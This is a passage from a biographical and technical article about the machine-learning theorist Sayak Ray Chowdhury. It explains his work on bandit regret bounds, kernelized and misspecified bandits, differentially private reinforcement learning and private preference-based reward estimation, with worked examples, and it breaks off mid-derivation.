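# Sayak Ray Chowdhury: a research career from bandit theory to the alignment of language models

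## Career outline and the basic concepts of the work

Sayak Ray Chowdhury works on the theory of machine learning. He is an assistant professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur (IIT Kanpur), a public university in northern India. His early papers concern bandit problems, in which a program learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. His later papers concern privacy and training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Most of his results are theorems about how much data a learning algorithm needs, or how much reward it loses while it learns.

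The dates of his degrees and earlier posts come from IIT Kanpur's profile of him.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Bachelor's degree, Jadavpur University, Kolkata |
| 2015 | Master's degree, Indian Institute of Science (IISc), Bangalore |
| 2021 | Doctorate, IISc |
| 2021–2022 | Postdoctoral associate, Boston University |
| 2022–2024 | Postdoctoral researcher, Microsoft Research India |
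| Since 2024 | Assistant professor, IIT Kanpur |

The month he moved to Kanpur is uncertain. The computer science department at IIT Kanpur announced his arrival in an undated notice, which appears among news items from late 2024. The Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE, 2025) listed him as an assistant professor in September 2025, and his university profile still gave that title in mid-2026.

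Aditya Gopalan supervised Sayak Ray Chowdhury's doctorate at IISc and has remained a co-author, from the bandit papers of 2017 to a 2026 paper on language models. At Microsoft, Chowdhury worked with Nagarajan Natarajan, who co-wrote his best-known work on preference training. Chowdhury's group at Kanpur, the MILAP lab, now works on privacy-preserving machine learning, sequential decisions under uncertainty, and language models.

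### Bandit problems and regret

The name "bandit problem" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines whose average payouts he does not know. On every turn he picks one machine and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. A website choosing which headline to show each visitor has the same problem, and so does a doctor choosing between two treatments for a series of patients.

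Researchers in this field score a learning algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen on turn $t$, the regret after $T$ turns is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

If two options have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, each choice of the worse one adds 0.1 to the regret, so a learner that chooses it 100 times has a regret of 10. The formula uses the average rewards rather than the actual ones, so a lucky run on the worse option does not reduce the regret.

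The obvious rule, trying each option once and then always taking the one with the higher average so far, can leave the learner stuck on the worse option. Suppose two machines each pay either 1 or nothing, and the better one pays out six times in ten and the worse one five times in ten. There is a 20 per cent chance (0.4 times 0.5) that on the first try the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays 1. The better machine's average is then zero and the other's can never fall to zero, so the learner never goes back. Over 10,000 turns it earns about 1,000 less than it would have on the better machine.

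So the learner has to explore, which means choosing options that do not look best in order to find out more about them. But exploration also reduces the reward. A learner that keeps alternating between the two machines can estimate almost exactly what each pays, and still loses 500 over the same 10,000 turns.

The amount of exploration needed depends on how close the machines' average payoffs are. After $n$ tries of each machine, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard deviation of about $0.7/\sqrt{n}$. The true difference is 0.1, which equals two standard deviations after about 200 tries of each machine. Those tries of the worse machine add about 20 to the regret. If the true difference were 0.01, the learner would need about 100 times as many tries, each adding a tenth as much regret, for a total of about 200. The total is larger, even though each mistake adds less,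 because close options take so many more tries to tell apart.

In practice the learner does not know the gap, so it cannot fix the number of tries beforehand. The upper confidence bound rule is a standard solution. The algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average observed reward, then chooses the option with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the algorithm tries that option more often, so an option can have the highest total because its rewards have been high or because the algorithm has hardly tried it. If the option is poor, its margin shrinks with further tries and the algorithm switches to another. With a fixed gap between the options, regret under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns.

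Theorems in the field usually give an upper limit on regret, ideally one that grows more slowly than the number of turns, $T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, a learner loses roughly 100 over 10,000 turns and 1,000 over a million, so its average loss per turn falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling. In much of his doctoral work, Chowdhury proves such limits for problems with too many options to try each one, where the learner has to assume that similar options give similar rewards.

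In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, each action helps to determine the learner's next state and so can affect later rewards. The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves the state unchanged, while another gives 0.5 and moves the learner to a state where every later step gives 0.9. Over ten steps, repeating the first action gives a total of 6, while taking the second gives 0.5 plus nine rewards of 0.9, or 8.6. Comparing only the immediate rewards would give the wrong answer, so the learner needs a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Regret now measures the loss against the best policy.

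### From preferences to rewards

A language model is also a policy. The situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the model assigns a probability to every possible response. However, there is no reward to observe, because the quality of an answer can't be measured directly, and people asked to rate answers out of ten use the scale inconsistently. Developers therefore tend to show a labeller two responses to the same prompt and record which one the labeller prefers, which is an easier judgement to make. These records are the preference data.

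To get from comparisons to rewards, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which grew out of work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 and Duncan Luce in 1959. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

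The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 5 points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any preference. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards.

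The BTL model is convenient, but it can represent only some patterns of preference. If labellers prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, the two reward gaps add up, so under the model they must prefer A to C about 88 per cent of the time. The model cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also gives each response a single reward, although two groups of labellers may want different things from an answer.

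### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, normally another neural network, so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible under the BTL formula. They then train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

Left to itself, the second stage tends to go wrong. The reward model has seen only a limited set of responses, and its scores for very different ones may be far too high. Training that pursues the score alone will find those errors. So developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the language model as it stood before preference training. In the standard form, they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

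$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and is zero when the two agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

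This problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ chooses the better response about 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1, so a small $\beta$ makes the policy depend heavily on the reward estimates.

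Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It runs the solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. It is hard to compute, but the BTL model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $c(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the BTL formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

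$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the preference data. Each record holds a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the labeller preferred (w for "winner") and the response $y_l$ they rejected (l for "loser"). The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over these records. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the language model's adjustable parameters. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed, and $\beta$ and $\sigma$ have the same meanings as before.

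The quantity $u_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if the trained policy is more likely than the reference policy to produce the response, negative if it is less likely, and zero if the probabilities are equal. The two policies are identical at the start of training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards become about 0.07 and −0.07, the BTL probability of the recorded preference rises to about 0.535, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

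Two features of the DPO loss matter for Chowdhury's later papers. First, the pairs on which the policy disagrees most with the label have the most influence on training. This is sensible when the label is right, but when the label reverses the true preference, DPO moves the policy most strongly in the wrong direction. The robust version of DPO that Chowdhury published with Anush Kini and Natarajan in 2024 corrects for such errors. Second, the derivation assumes that the language model can represent the best policy exactly. A real network has a limited number of parameters and may be unable to do this, in which case DPO and two-stage RLHF may no longer be equivalent.

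### A shared estimation problem

In bandit terms, a prompt is a situation, a response is an option and the hidden reward is the unknown average payout. The dueling bandit, an established bandit problem, has the same kind of feedback as preference data, since the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes learning from preference data as an offline variant of this problem, meaning that the comparisons already exist and the learner cannot ask for more. The paper's goal is to find, for a new prompt, a response that very probably beats one newly sampled from the reference policy.

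Comparisons can provide little information. Under the BTL model, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses gives a preference probability of only 0.525. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 1,600 comparisons, whereas detecting a gap of 0.1 in payouts, at the same threshold of two standard deviations, took about 200 tries of each slot machine.

The two problems differ in how the data is chosen. A bandit algorithm chooses what to try next, and its mistakes reduce the reward it collects while learning, so regret is the natural measure of its performance. Standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset. If the reference policy almost never produces a certain kind of good answer, the dataset will hardly contain it, and a better loss function cannot supply the missing evidence.

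That difference disappears when developers gather new comparisons during training. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) presents alignment, or making a model behave as people intend, as a series of choices under uncertainty: which preferences to ask about, when to update the reward model, and how to adjust the policy. Some of the methods it covers give extra weight to responses the learner knows little about, much as the upper confidence bound rule does with slot machines. In both fields, the learner has to estimate a hidden reward from limited and noisy feedback. When it can choose its own data, it also has to decide which uncertainties are worth resolving.

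## Bandits and reinforcement learning at the Indian Institute of Science, 2015–2021

Chowdhury finished his master's degree at IISc in June 2015 with a thesis titled *A Game Theoretic Approach to Robust Optimization*. Robust optimization means finding decisions that work well even when uncertain quantities take their worst values. A game-theoretic approach models the uncertainty as an opponent who picks those values. He moved from the computer science department to electrical communication engineering for his doctorate under Gopalan. A Google fellowship supported him from 2017 to 2021, according to IIT Kanpur.

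He completed his doctorate in July 2021 and published his first paper on privacy the same year. He lists the thesis as *Online Reinforcement Learning in Large and Structured Environments*, but the institute's repository omits "Online" from the title. "Online" means the learner has no separate practice period, so every trial counts towards the total reward. "Large" means there are too many options to try each one.

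With $N$ unrelated options, the best regret that an algorithm can guarantee after $T$ turns grows like $\sqrt{NT}$. For 100 options and 10,000 turns, that is about 1,000, or 0.1 per turn. For a million options, it is about 100,000, which is a useless guarantee if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because regret then cannot exceed 10,000. Many practical problems have infinitely many options. The learning rate of a neural network, for example, can take any value in a range. With so many options, the learner can only succeed if trying one also gives information about others.

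### How a kernel encodes similarity

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, study this problem when $d$ numbers describe each option $x$. An unknown function $f$ gives the average reward $f(x)$, and the learner sees that value plus noise. To connect the options, the learner uses a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two options are. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

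$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical options and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length $l$ sets how fast it falls. With $l = 0.2$, options 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.88, and options 0.5 apart have one of 0.04.

Each kernel determines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and assigns every function in the set a norm. The norm is large for functions that change sharply between similar options. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that $f$ belongs to this set and that the learner knows an upper limit $B$ on its norm. For the squared exponential kernel it follows that

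$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le B\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $l = 0.2$, the average rewards of two options 0.01 apart can differ by at most 0.05.

### Two ways to choose the next option

Both of the paper's algorithms keep an estimate $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for every option. They compute these by Gaussian process regression, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it after each reward. The distribution is only a tool for calculation, since the true $f$ is fixed and the noise need not be Gaussian.

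Suppose the first trial gives a reward of 1, with $l = 0.2$ and a regularization parameter, which sets how strongly the method pulls its estimates towards zero, of 1. The option just tried has an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.71. For an untried option 0.1 away, the values are 0.44 and 0.78. For an option 0.5 away, they are 0.02 and 1.00, almost the same as before the trial.

The first algorithm, Improved GP-UCB, picks the option with the highest value of $\mu(x) + \beta_t\sigma(x)$, where

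$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The maximum information gain, $\gamma_{t-1}$, is the most that $t-1$ trials could reveal about $f$. Of the three options in the example, the algorithm would choose the near neighbour if $\beta_t$ were 1 and the distant option if it were 3.

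The earlier GP-UCB algorithm, by Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues, set this multiplier to $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\gamma_{t-1}\ln^3(t/\delta)}$. With $B = R = 1$, an information gain of 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, the old formula gives about 1,530 on turn 1,000 and the new one about 6. A multiplier of 1,530 outweighs the estimates, so the learner explores almost regardless of what it has found.

The second algorithm, GP-TS, applies Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933. Each turn, it draws a function at random from the current distribution and picks the option where that function is highest, so it usually picks promising options but sometimes tries uncertain ones. Chowdhury and Gopalan widen the distribution by a factor almost equal to $\beta_t$ before drawing. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) describes this widening as a way to ensure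 enough exploration and simplify the proof.

### The concentration inequality and the regret bounds

The guarantee requires $f(x)$ to lie within $\beta_t\sigma(x)$ of the estimate for every option on every turn. This is hard to prove because the learner's choices depend on earlier noise. The learner is more likely to try options near one that gave a lucky reward than near one that gave an unlucky reward, so the usual formulas for averages of independent errors do not apply. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári solved the problem in 2011 for options with finitely many features. But their bound grows with the number of features, and the squared exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many.

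Chowdhury and Gopalan's new inequality removes that dependence. Let $\varepsilon_{1:t}$ be the list of noise terms so far and $K_t$ the table of similarities between the options tried. If $K_t$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, on all turns at once,

$$\varepsilon_{1:t}^{\top}\,(K_t^{-1}+I)^{-1}\,\varepsilon_{1:t} \;\le\; 2R^2 \ln\frac{\sqrt{\det(I+K_t)}}{\delta}.$$

The left side measures the accumulated noise relative to the data collected in each direction, which is why such results are called self-normalized. The right side depends only on the options tried, and the maximum information gain limits its size.

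The proof begins with any function $g$ and, taking $R = 1$, the quantity $\exp\big(\sum_s \varepsilon_s g(x_s) - \tfrac12\sum_s g(x_s)^2\big)$. Its expected value is at most 1, however the learner chooses its options. Averaging over functions $g$ drawn from the Gaussian process preserves this property and gives a quantity whose exponent contains the left side of the inequality. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so taking logarithms gives the bound for one turn. A standard stopping-time argument extends it to all turns at once. A more general version, which does not need $K_t$ to be invertible, also averages over sequences of numbers. The paper calls this pair of averages a "double mixture".

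The regret bound needs two more steps. When the margins hold, the loss on turn $t$ is at most $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$, because the chosen option's upper limit is at least as high as the best average reward. And the uncertainties of the chosen options add up to at most a multiple of $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, since trying an uncertain option makes it less uncertain. Together these give a regret of order

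$$\sqrt{T}\,\big(B\sqrt{\gamma_T} + \gamma_T\big).$$

The bound of Srinivas and colleagues has an extra factor of $\ln^{3/2}T$ in its second term, about 33 when $T$ is 30,000. Their proof also requires bounded noise, while the new one allows any sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more likely than under a Gaussian curve. The bound for GP-TS is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ because the proof replaces the continuous range of options with a fine grid. To the authors' knowledge, it was still the first such guarantee for Thompson sampling with infinitely many options and a fixed unknown function of this general kind.

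The experimental results were more mixed than the theoretical ones. On simulated functions that satisfied the assumptions, over 30,000 turns and 25 trials, Improved GP-UCB had the lowest regret of the five methods compared. On two standard test functions, for which no method had the right kernel, two older rules did better than Improved GP-UCB. On temperature readings from 54 sensors in an Intel laboratory, Improved GP-UCB only matched GP-UCB, and GP-TS beat both. For the temperature data, the authors set the information gain to 1 by cross-validation instead of using its theoretical value, so the test provides little evidence about the new formula.

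### The difficulty with rough functions

A bound of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ is useful only if $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. This holds for the squared exponential kernel, where $\gamma_T$ grows like a power of $\ln T$, but that kernel assumes extremely smooth functions. The Matérn kernels, which are common in practice, allow rougher functions when their parameter $\nu$ is small. For them $\gamma_T$ grows roughly like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, so the bound is not useful when $\nu$ is $d/2$ or less. With $d = 4$ and $\nu = 1.5$, the bound grows roughly like $T^{1.07}$, faster than the number of turns.

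Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, showed that the algorithm itself could do better with a different regularization parameter. Chowdhury and Gopalan had kept it close to 1, but Whitehouse and colleagues let it grow with the number of turns, like $T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$ for Matérn kernels. They chose this rate to balance two effects of a larger parameter, which biases the estimates further towards zero but also reduces the information gain. The regret then grows like $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, which is always slower than $T$. In the example, the exponent falls from 1.07 to 0.86, though the best possible is 0.79.

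They also pointed out that Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis already contained a closely related inequality, which the 2017 paper and other central work on kernel bandits had not cited. The two inequalities agree when the regularization parameter is 1, but the older one is much easier to adjust to other values, and the improvement for rough functions depends on that adjustment.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the algorithm. Wang and Zhang (2023) proved in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* that GP-UCB with the 2017 settings cannot reach the best rate for Matérn kernels when $\nu$ is more than about $0.81d$. It cannot do so for any $\nu$ with the settings of Whitehouse and colleagues. A sharper inequality cannot fix the method in general either, because Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*,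 constructed a kernel for which the 2017 margin is already as narrow as possible, up to a constant factor. It is not known whether this also holds for a Matérn kernel on its own.

The extra width comes from using the same rewards both to choose options and to judge them. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) avoids it by making two versions of each reward, one with artificial noise added and one with the same noise subtracted. If the original noise is Gaussian with a known variance, the errors in the two versions are independent. The algorithm uses one version to choose options and the other to judge them. Combined with a step that eliminates poor options in phases, this brings its regret close to the best possible rate.

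### When a linear method fails

Linear bandits are a simpler way to share information between options. Each option has $d$ known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. OFUL, a standard algorithm, achieves a regret of about $d\sqrt{T}$ regardless of the number of options. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) studied what happens when the rewards do not follow the linear rule. Avishek Ghosh was then at the University of California, Berkeley.

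Suppose, for example, that two options have a single feature, with values 1 and 2, and average rewards of −1 and −0.5. The second option is better, but any weight fitted to the data is negative, so the model predicts that the option with the larger feature is worse. The algorithm settles on the first option and earns 0.5 less per turn than it would with the second. More data does not help, because no single weight can produce both averages.

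Ghosh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. Any method with regret near $d\sqrt{T}$ on all truly linear problems must have regret proportional to $T$ on some problem where just one option departs from linearity. Suppose a linear problem has about $\sqrt{T}$ options. The method can try inferior options only about $\sqrt{T}$ times in total, so it tries at least one of them only a few times. If that option's reward is then raised until it is the best, the method collects too few of its rewards to detect the change, and there is a fixed chance that it will keep choosing other options almost to the end.

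Their remedy, an algorithm called Robust Linear Bandit, first tests for linearity. It tries $d+1$ options $k$ times each, fits a linear model to the first $d$, and predicts a range for the reward of the last one. It then compares this with the range that option's actual rewards suggest. If the ranges overlap, it uses OFUL from then on. Otherwise it ignores the features and uses the ordinary upper confidence bound rule, with a regret of about $\sqrt{NT}$.

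The test works only when departures from linearity are widespread enough for almost any $d+1$ options to reveal them. It will usually miss a single option that departs from linearity, so the algorithm offers no protection in the case that the impossibility proof relies on. The algorithm also never revisits its decision, so if the test wrongly approves the linear model, the losses can grow in proportion to $T$. The regret bound includes a term for the probability of this error.

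The number of tries per option also matters in practice. One experiment used 20,000 records of Yahoo search-ranking data, grouped into 500 options with 50 features each. With 70 tries per option, the algorithm correctly rejected the linear model, but the test took 3,570 turns and built up high regret. With 10 tries, the algorithm wrongly chose OFUL.

### Heavy-tailed rewards and changing states

The rest of the doctoral work relaxed other assumptions of the 2017 kernel paper, beginning with sub-Gaussian noise. Network delays and price changes can take extreme values far more often than such noise allows, and one extreme value can badly distort an estimate. In their NeurIPS 2019 paper, Chowdhury and Gopalan truncate the rewards to limit this distortion. In the talk *Online Reinforcement Learning in Large and Structured Environments*, Chowdhury (2022) reported upper and lower regret bounds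 of roughly $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ for rewards whose squares have a finite average, about the same rate as for sub-Gaussian noise.

In a 2019 AISTATS paper, Chowdhury and Gopalan extended the kernel method from bandit problems, which have no changing state, to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and actions. The kernels compare state-action pairs, and the learner uses them to estimate the average reward and the next state. According to Chowdhury's thesis, versions of both the upper-confidence and the sampling approach have regret bounds in this setting. The bounds depend on the effective dimension of the function sets that the kernels define.

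With Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, of the French research institute Inria, they then studied processes that a limited number of parameters can describe. In their AISTATS 2021 paper, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is

$$P_\theta(s' \mid s,a) = \exp\big(\theta^{\top}F(s',s,a) - Z_{s,a}(\theta)\big),$$

where $F$ is a list of $d$ known features, $\theta$ contains the unknown parameters, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian, Bernoulli and gamma distributions. Chowdhury gave the example of a queue in which only the arrival rate is unknown. A method that treats every state separately has to learn the same rate again at each queue length, while this model has a single number to estimate. It also covers linear control systems with Gaussian noise, which earlier linear models of decision processes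 left out.

Before each episode, their algorithm finds the parameters that best fit the data and the others that remain plausible. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable plausible parameters. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret grows like $dH^2\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a constant that depends on how nonlinear the model is.

The method depends on a reliable range of plausible parameters, and constructing such ranges became a subject in its own right. With Maillard, Gopalan and Patrick Saux, Chowdhury developed them for exponential families in general, in work published at the COLT conference in 2023. One application is estimating the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution together, a problem that arises well outside reinforcement learning.

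## Boston and Microsoft Research India, 2021–2024: from private learning to noisy preferences

The methods in Chowdhury's thesis choose each action using the rewards of earlier ones. When those rewards come from people, a new recommendation can reveal something about a previous user. If a health app stops suggesting a treatment soon after one patient tries it, an observer may guess that the treatment failed. Chowdhury began working on this problem in 2021, while still at IISc, with Xingyu Zhou of Wayne State University.

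### Differential privacy

Their work uses differential privacy, a definition that dates from 2006. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one person's data. A randomized algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of outputs $E$,

$$P[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in E] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. When $\delta = 0$, the guarantee is called "pure", and one person's data can raise the probability of any output by at most about 11 per cent if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or multiply it by up to about 2.7 if $\varepsilon = 1$. A positive $\delta$ allows a small excess over this limit. Algorithms meet the definition by adding random noise, which makes their estimates less accurate and so tends to increase regret.

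The definition is too strict for personalized advice, because a patient's treatment has to depend on that patient's own data. Joint differential privacy applies the limit only to the actions recommended to everyone else, so it protects a patient even if all the other patients share their recommendations with each other.

In *Adaptive Control of Differentially Private Linear Quadratic Systems*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Shroff (2021) applied joint privacy to systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. Earlier work on private reinforcement learning had covered only finite sets of states and actions. Their algorithm learns the system from running totals over past episodes and protects these totals with a binary tree. Each node stores a noisy sum over a block of episodes, so a total over 1,000 episodes needs at most 10 noisy numbers. The extra regret from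 privacy grows like $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ to a quarter doubles the extra regret.

Later that year, Chowdhury and Zhou (2021), in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, returned to finite problems and compared joint privacy with a stronger form, local privacy, in which users randomize their data before sending it. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, their value-based algorithm has regret of order

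$$\sqrt{SAH^3T} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{(joint)}, \qquad \sqrt{SAH^3T} + \frac{S^2A\sqrt{H^5T}}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{(local)},$$

apart from logarithms. The joint privacy term does not grow with $T$, so over a long run it becomes negligible. The local term grows as fast as the ordinary regret and never does. They also proved the first regret bounds for private policy optimization, which adjusts the policy directly.

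### Central, local and shuffle privacy

In the central model, users give their raw data to a server and trust it to add the noise. In the local model, users don't have to trust the server, but each must add enough noise to protect their own data, and the noise accumulates across users. Shuffle privacy is a compromise in which users add a little noise and send their data to a shuffler, which puts a batch of messages in random order before the server sees them. Because the server cannot match a message to a person, each user can add less noise than in the local model.

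In *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits*, Chowdhury and Zhou (2022) analysed how much the shuffle model helps when a learner sees information about each user, such as a medical history, before choosing an action. If each of $T$ users appears once, regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ in the central model and $T^{3/4}$ in the local one. They proved a rate of $T^{3/5}$ for the shuffle model. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 1,000 in the central model, 4,000 in the shuffle model and 32,000 in the local model. A larger batch hides people better but makes the server wait longer before it updates its model.

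In *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021), Garcelon, Chaudhuri and colleagues independently studied the same problem and reported a rate of $T^{2/3}$. They used separate schedules for shuffling and for updating the model. Chowdhury and Zhou proved that one fixed schedule was enough, and wrote that they believed the other group's analysis of adaptive updates had a fundamental gap.

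For the ordinary bandit problem with $K$ options, Chowdhury and Zhou (2022), in *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, removed the cost of distrust almost completely. Their algorithm tries each remaining option on a batch of new users, doubles the batch size each round and drops options that are clearly worse. Each user rounds the reward to an integer and adds a small share of noise. A cryptographic protocol then gives the server only the total. The shares add up to the same kind of noise that a trusted server would have added, so the regret has the same order as in the central model, with pure privacy:

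$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a} + \frac{K\log T}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between option $a$ and the best one. Take ten options, nine of them worse by 0.1, a million turns and a budget of 0.5. Without constants, the formula gives about 1,520. The local model multiplies the first term by $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead, which gives about 4,970.

Both bandit papers date from Chowdhury's time at Boston University, which supported him with a postdoctoral fellowship. His publications page, *Research*, also lists a 2022 workshop paper on learning with limited feedback that he wrote with Aditya Gangrade and the Boston professors Ashok Cutkosky and Venkatesh Saligrama.

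### Private reward estimation

At Microsoft Research India, Chowdhury extended his work on privacy to preference data. A labeller's choice between two answers about religion or medicine, for example, can reveal personal views. He and Zhou presented a first version of the work at a workshop in 2023. Natarajan joined them for the full paper, which appeared at AISTATS in 2024.

In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) treat the prompts and responses as public and protect only the label, which records the response the labeller preferred. They assume the BTL model and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and they estimate the weights from $n$ comparisons.

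For local privacy they use randomized response, a survey technique from 1965. Each labeller reports the true preference with probability $1-q$ and the reverse with probability $q$, where

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The ratio of the two probabilities is then exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$, the most the definition allows. With a budget of 1, the labeller reverses the answer about 27 per cent of the time, so nobody reading the record can be sure what the labeller thought. The guarantee covers one label at a time, so a labeller who answers many related questions has weaker protection overall.

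The flips make preferences look weaker than they are. A reward gap of 2 gives a true preference probability of 0.88, but after randomized response with a privacy budget of 1, the recorded probability is 0.68. A learner that ignored the flips would infer a gap of about 0.74. More data would not help, because the error does not average out.

One remedy is to include the flips in the probability model and find the weights that make the recorded labels most likely. The authors could bound the error of this method only when the budget exceeded a threshold that depends on the size of the features and weights. That rules out strong privacy. They therefore changed the loss. If $\ell(\text{recorded})$ is the usual loss on the recorded label and $\ell(\text{reversed})$ the loss on its opposite, the corrected loss is

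$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-q)\,\ell(\text{recorded}) - q\,\ell(\text{reversed})}{1-2q}.$$

Suppose the loss is 0.3 on the true label and 1.3 on the false one, and $q$ is 0.2. When the record is right, the corrected loss is about −0.03. When it is wrong, the corrected loss is about 1.63. The average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.3, the loss on the true label. This works for any numbers: the terms in the false label cancel, and those in the true label add up to $(1-q)^2-q^2$, which equals $1-2q$. (The privacy paper leaves out the division by $1-2q$, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum.)

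*Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2013 paper by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, had already given an unbiased estimator of this kind for any loss in binary classification with randomly flipped labels. Natarajan was then at the University of Texas at Austin. Chowdhury and colleagues note the similarity but explain that the 2013 analysis concerned how well a classifier predicts, whereas they needed to bound the error in the reward weights.

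Their bound on that error has the order

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Without privacy the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the fraction in front is the cost of privacy. Substituting $q = 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ gives

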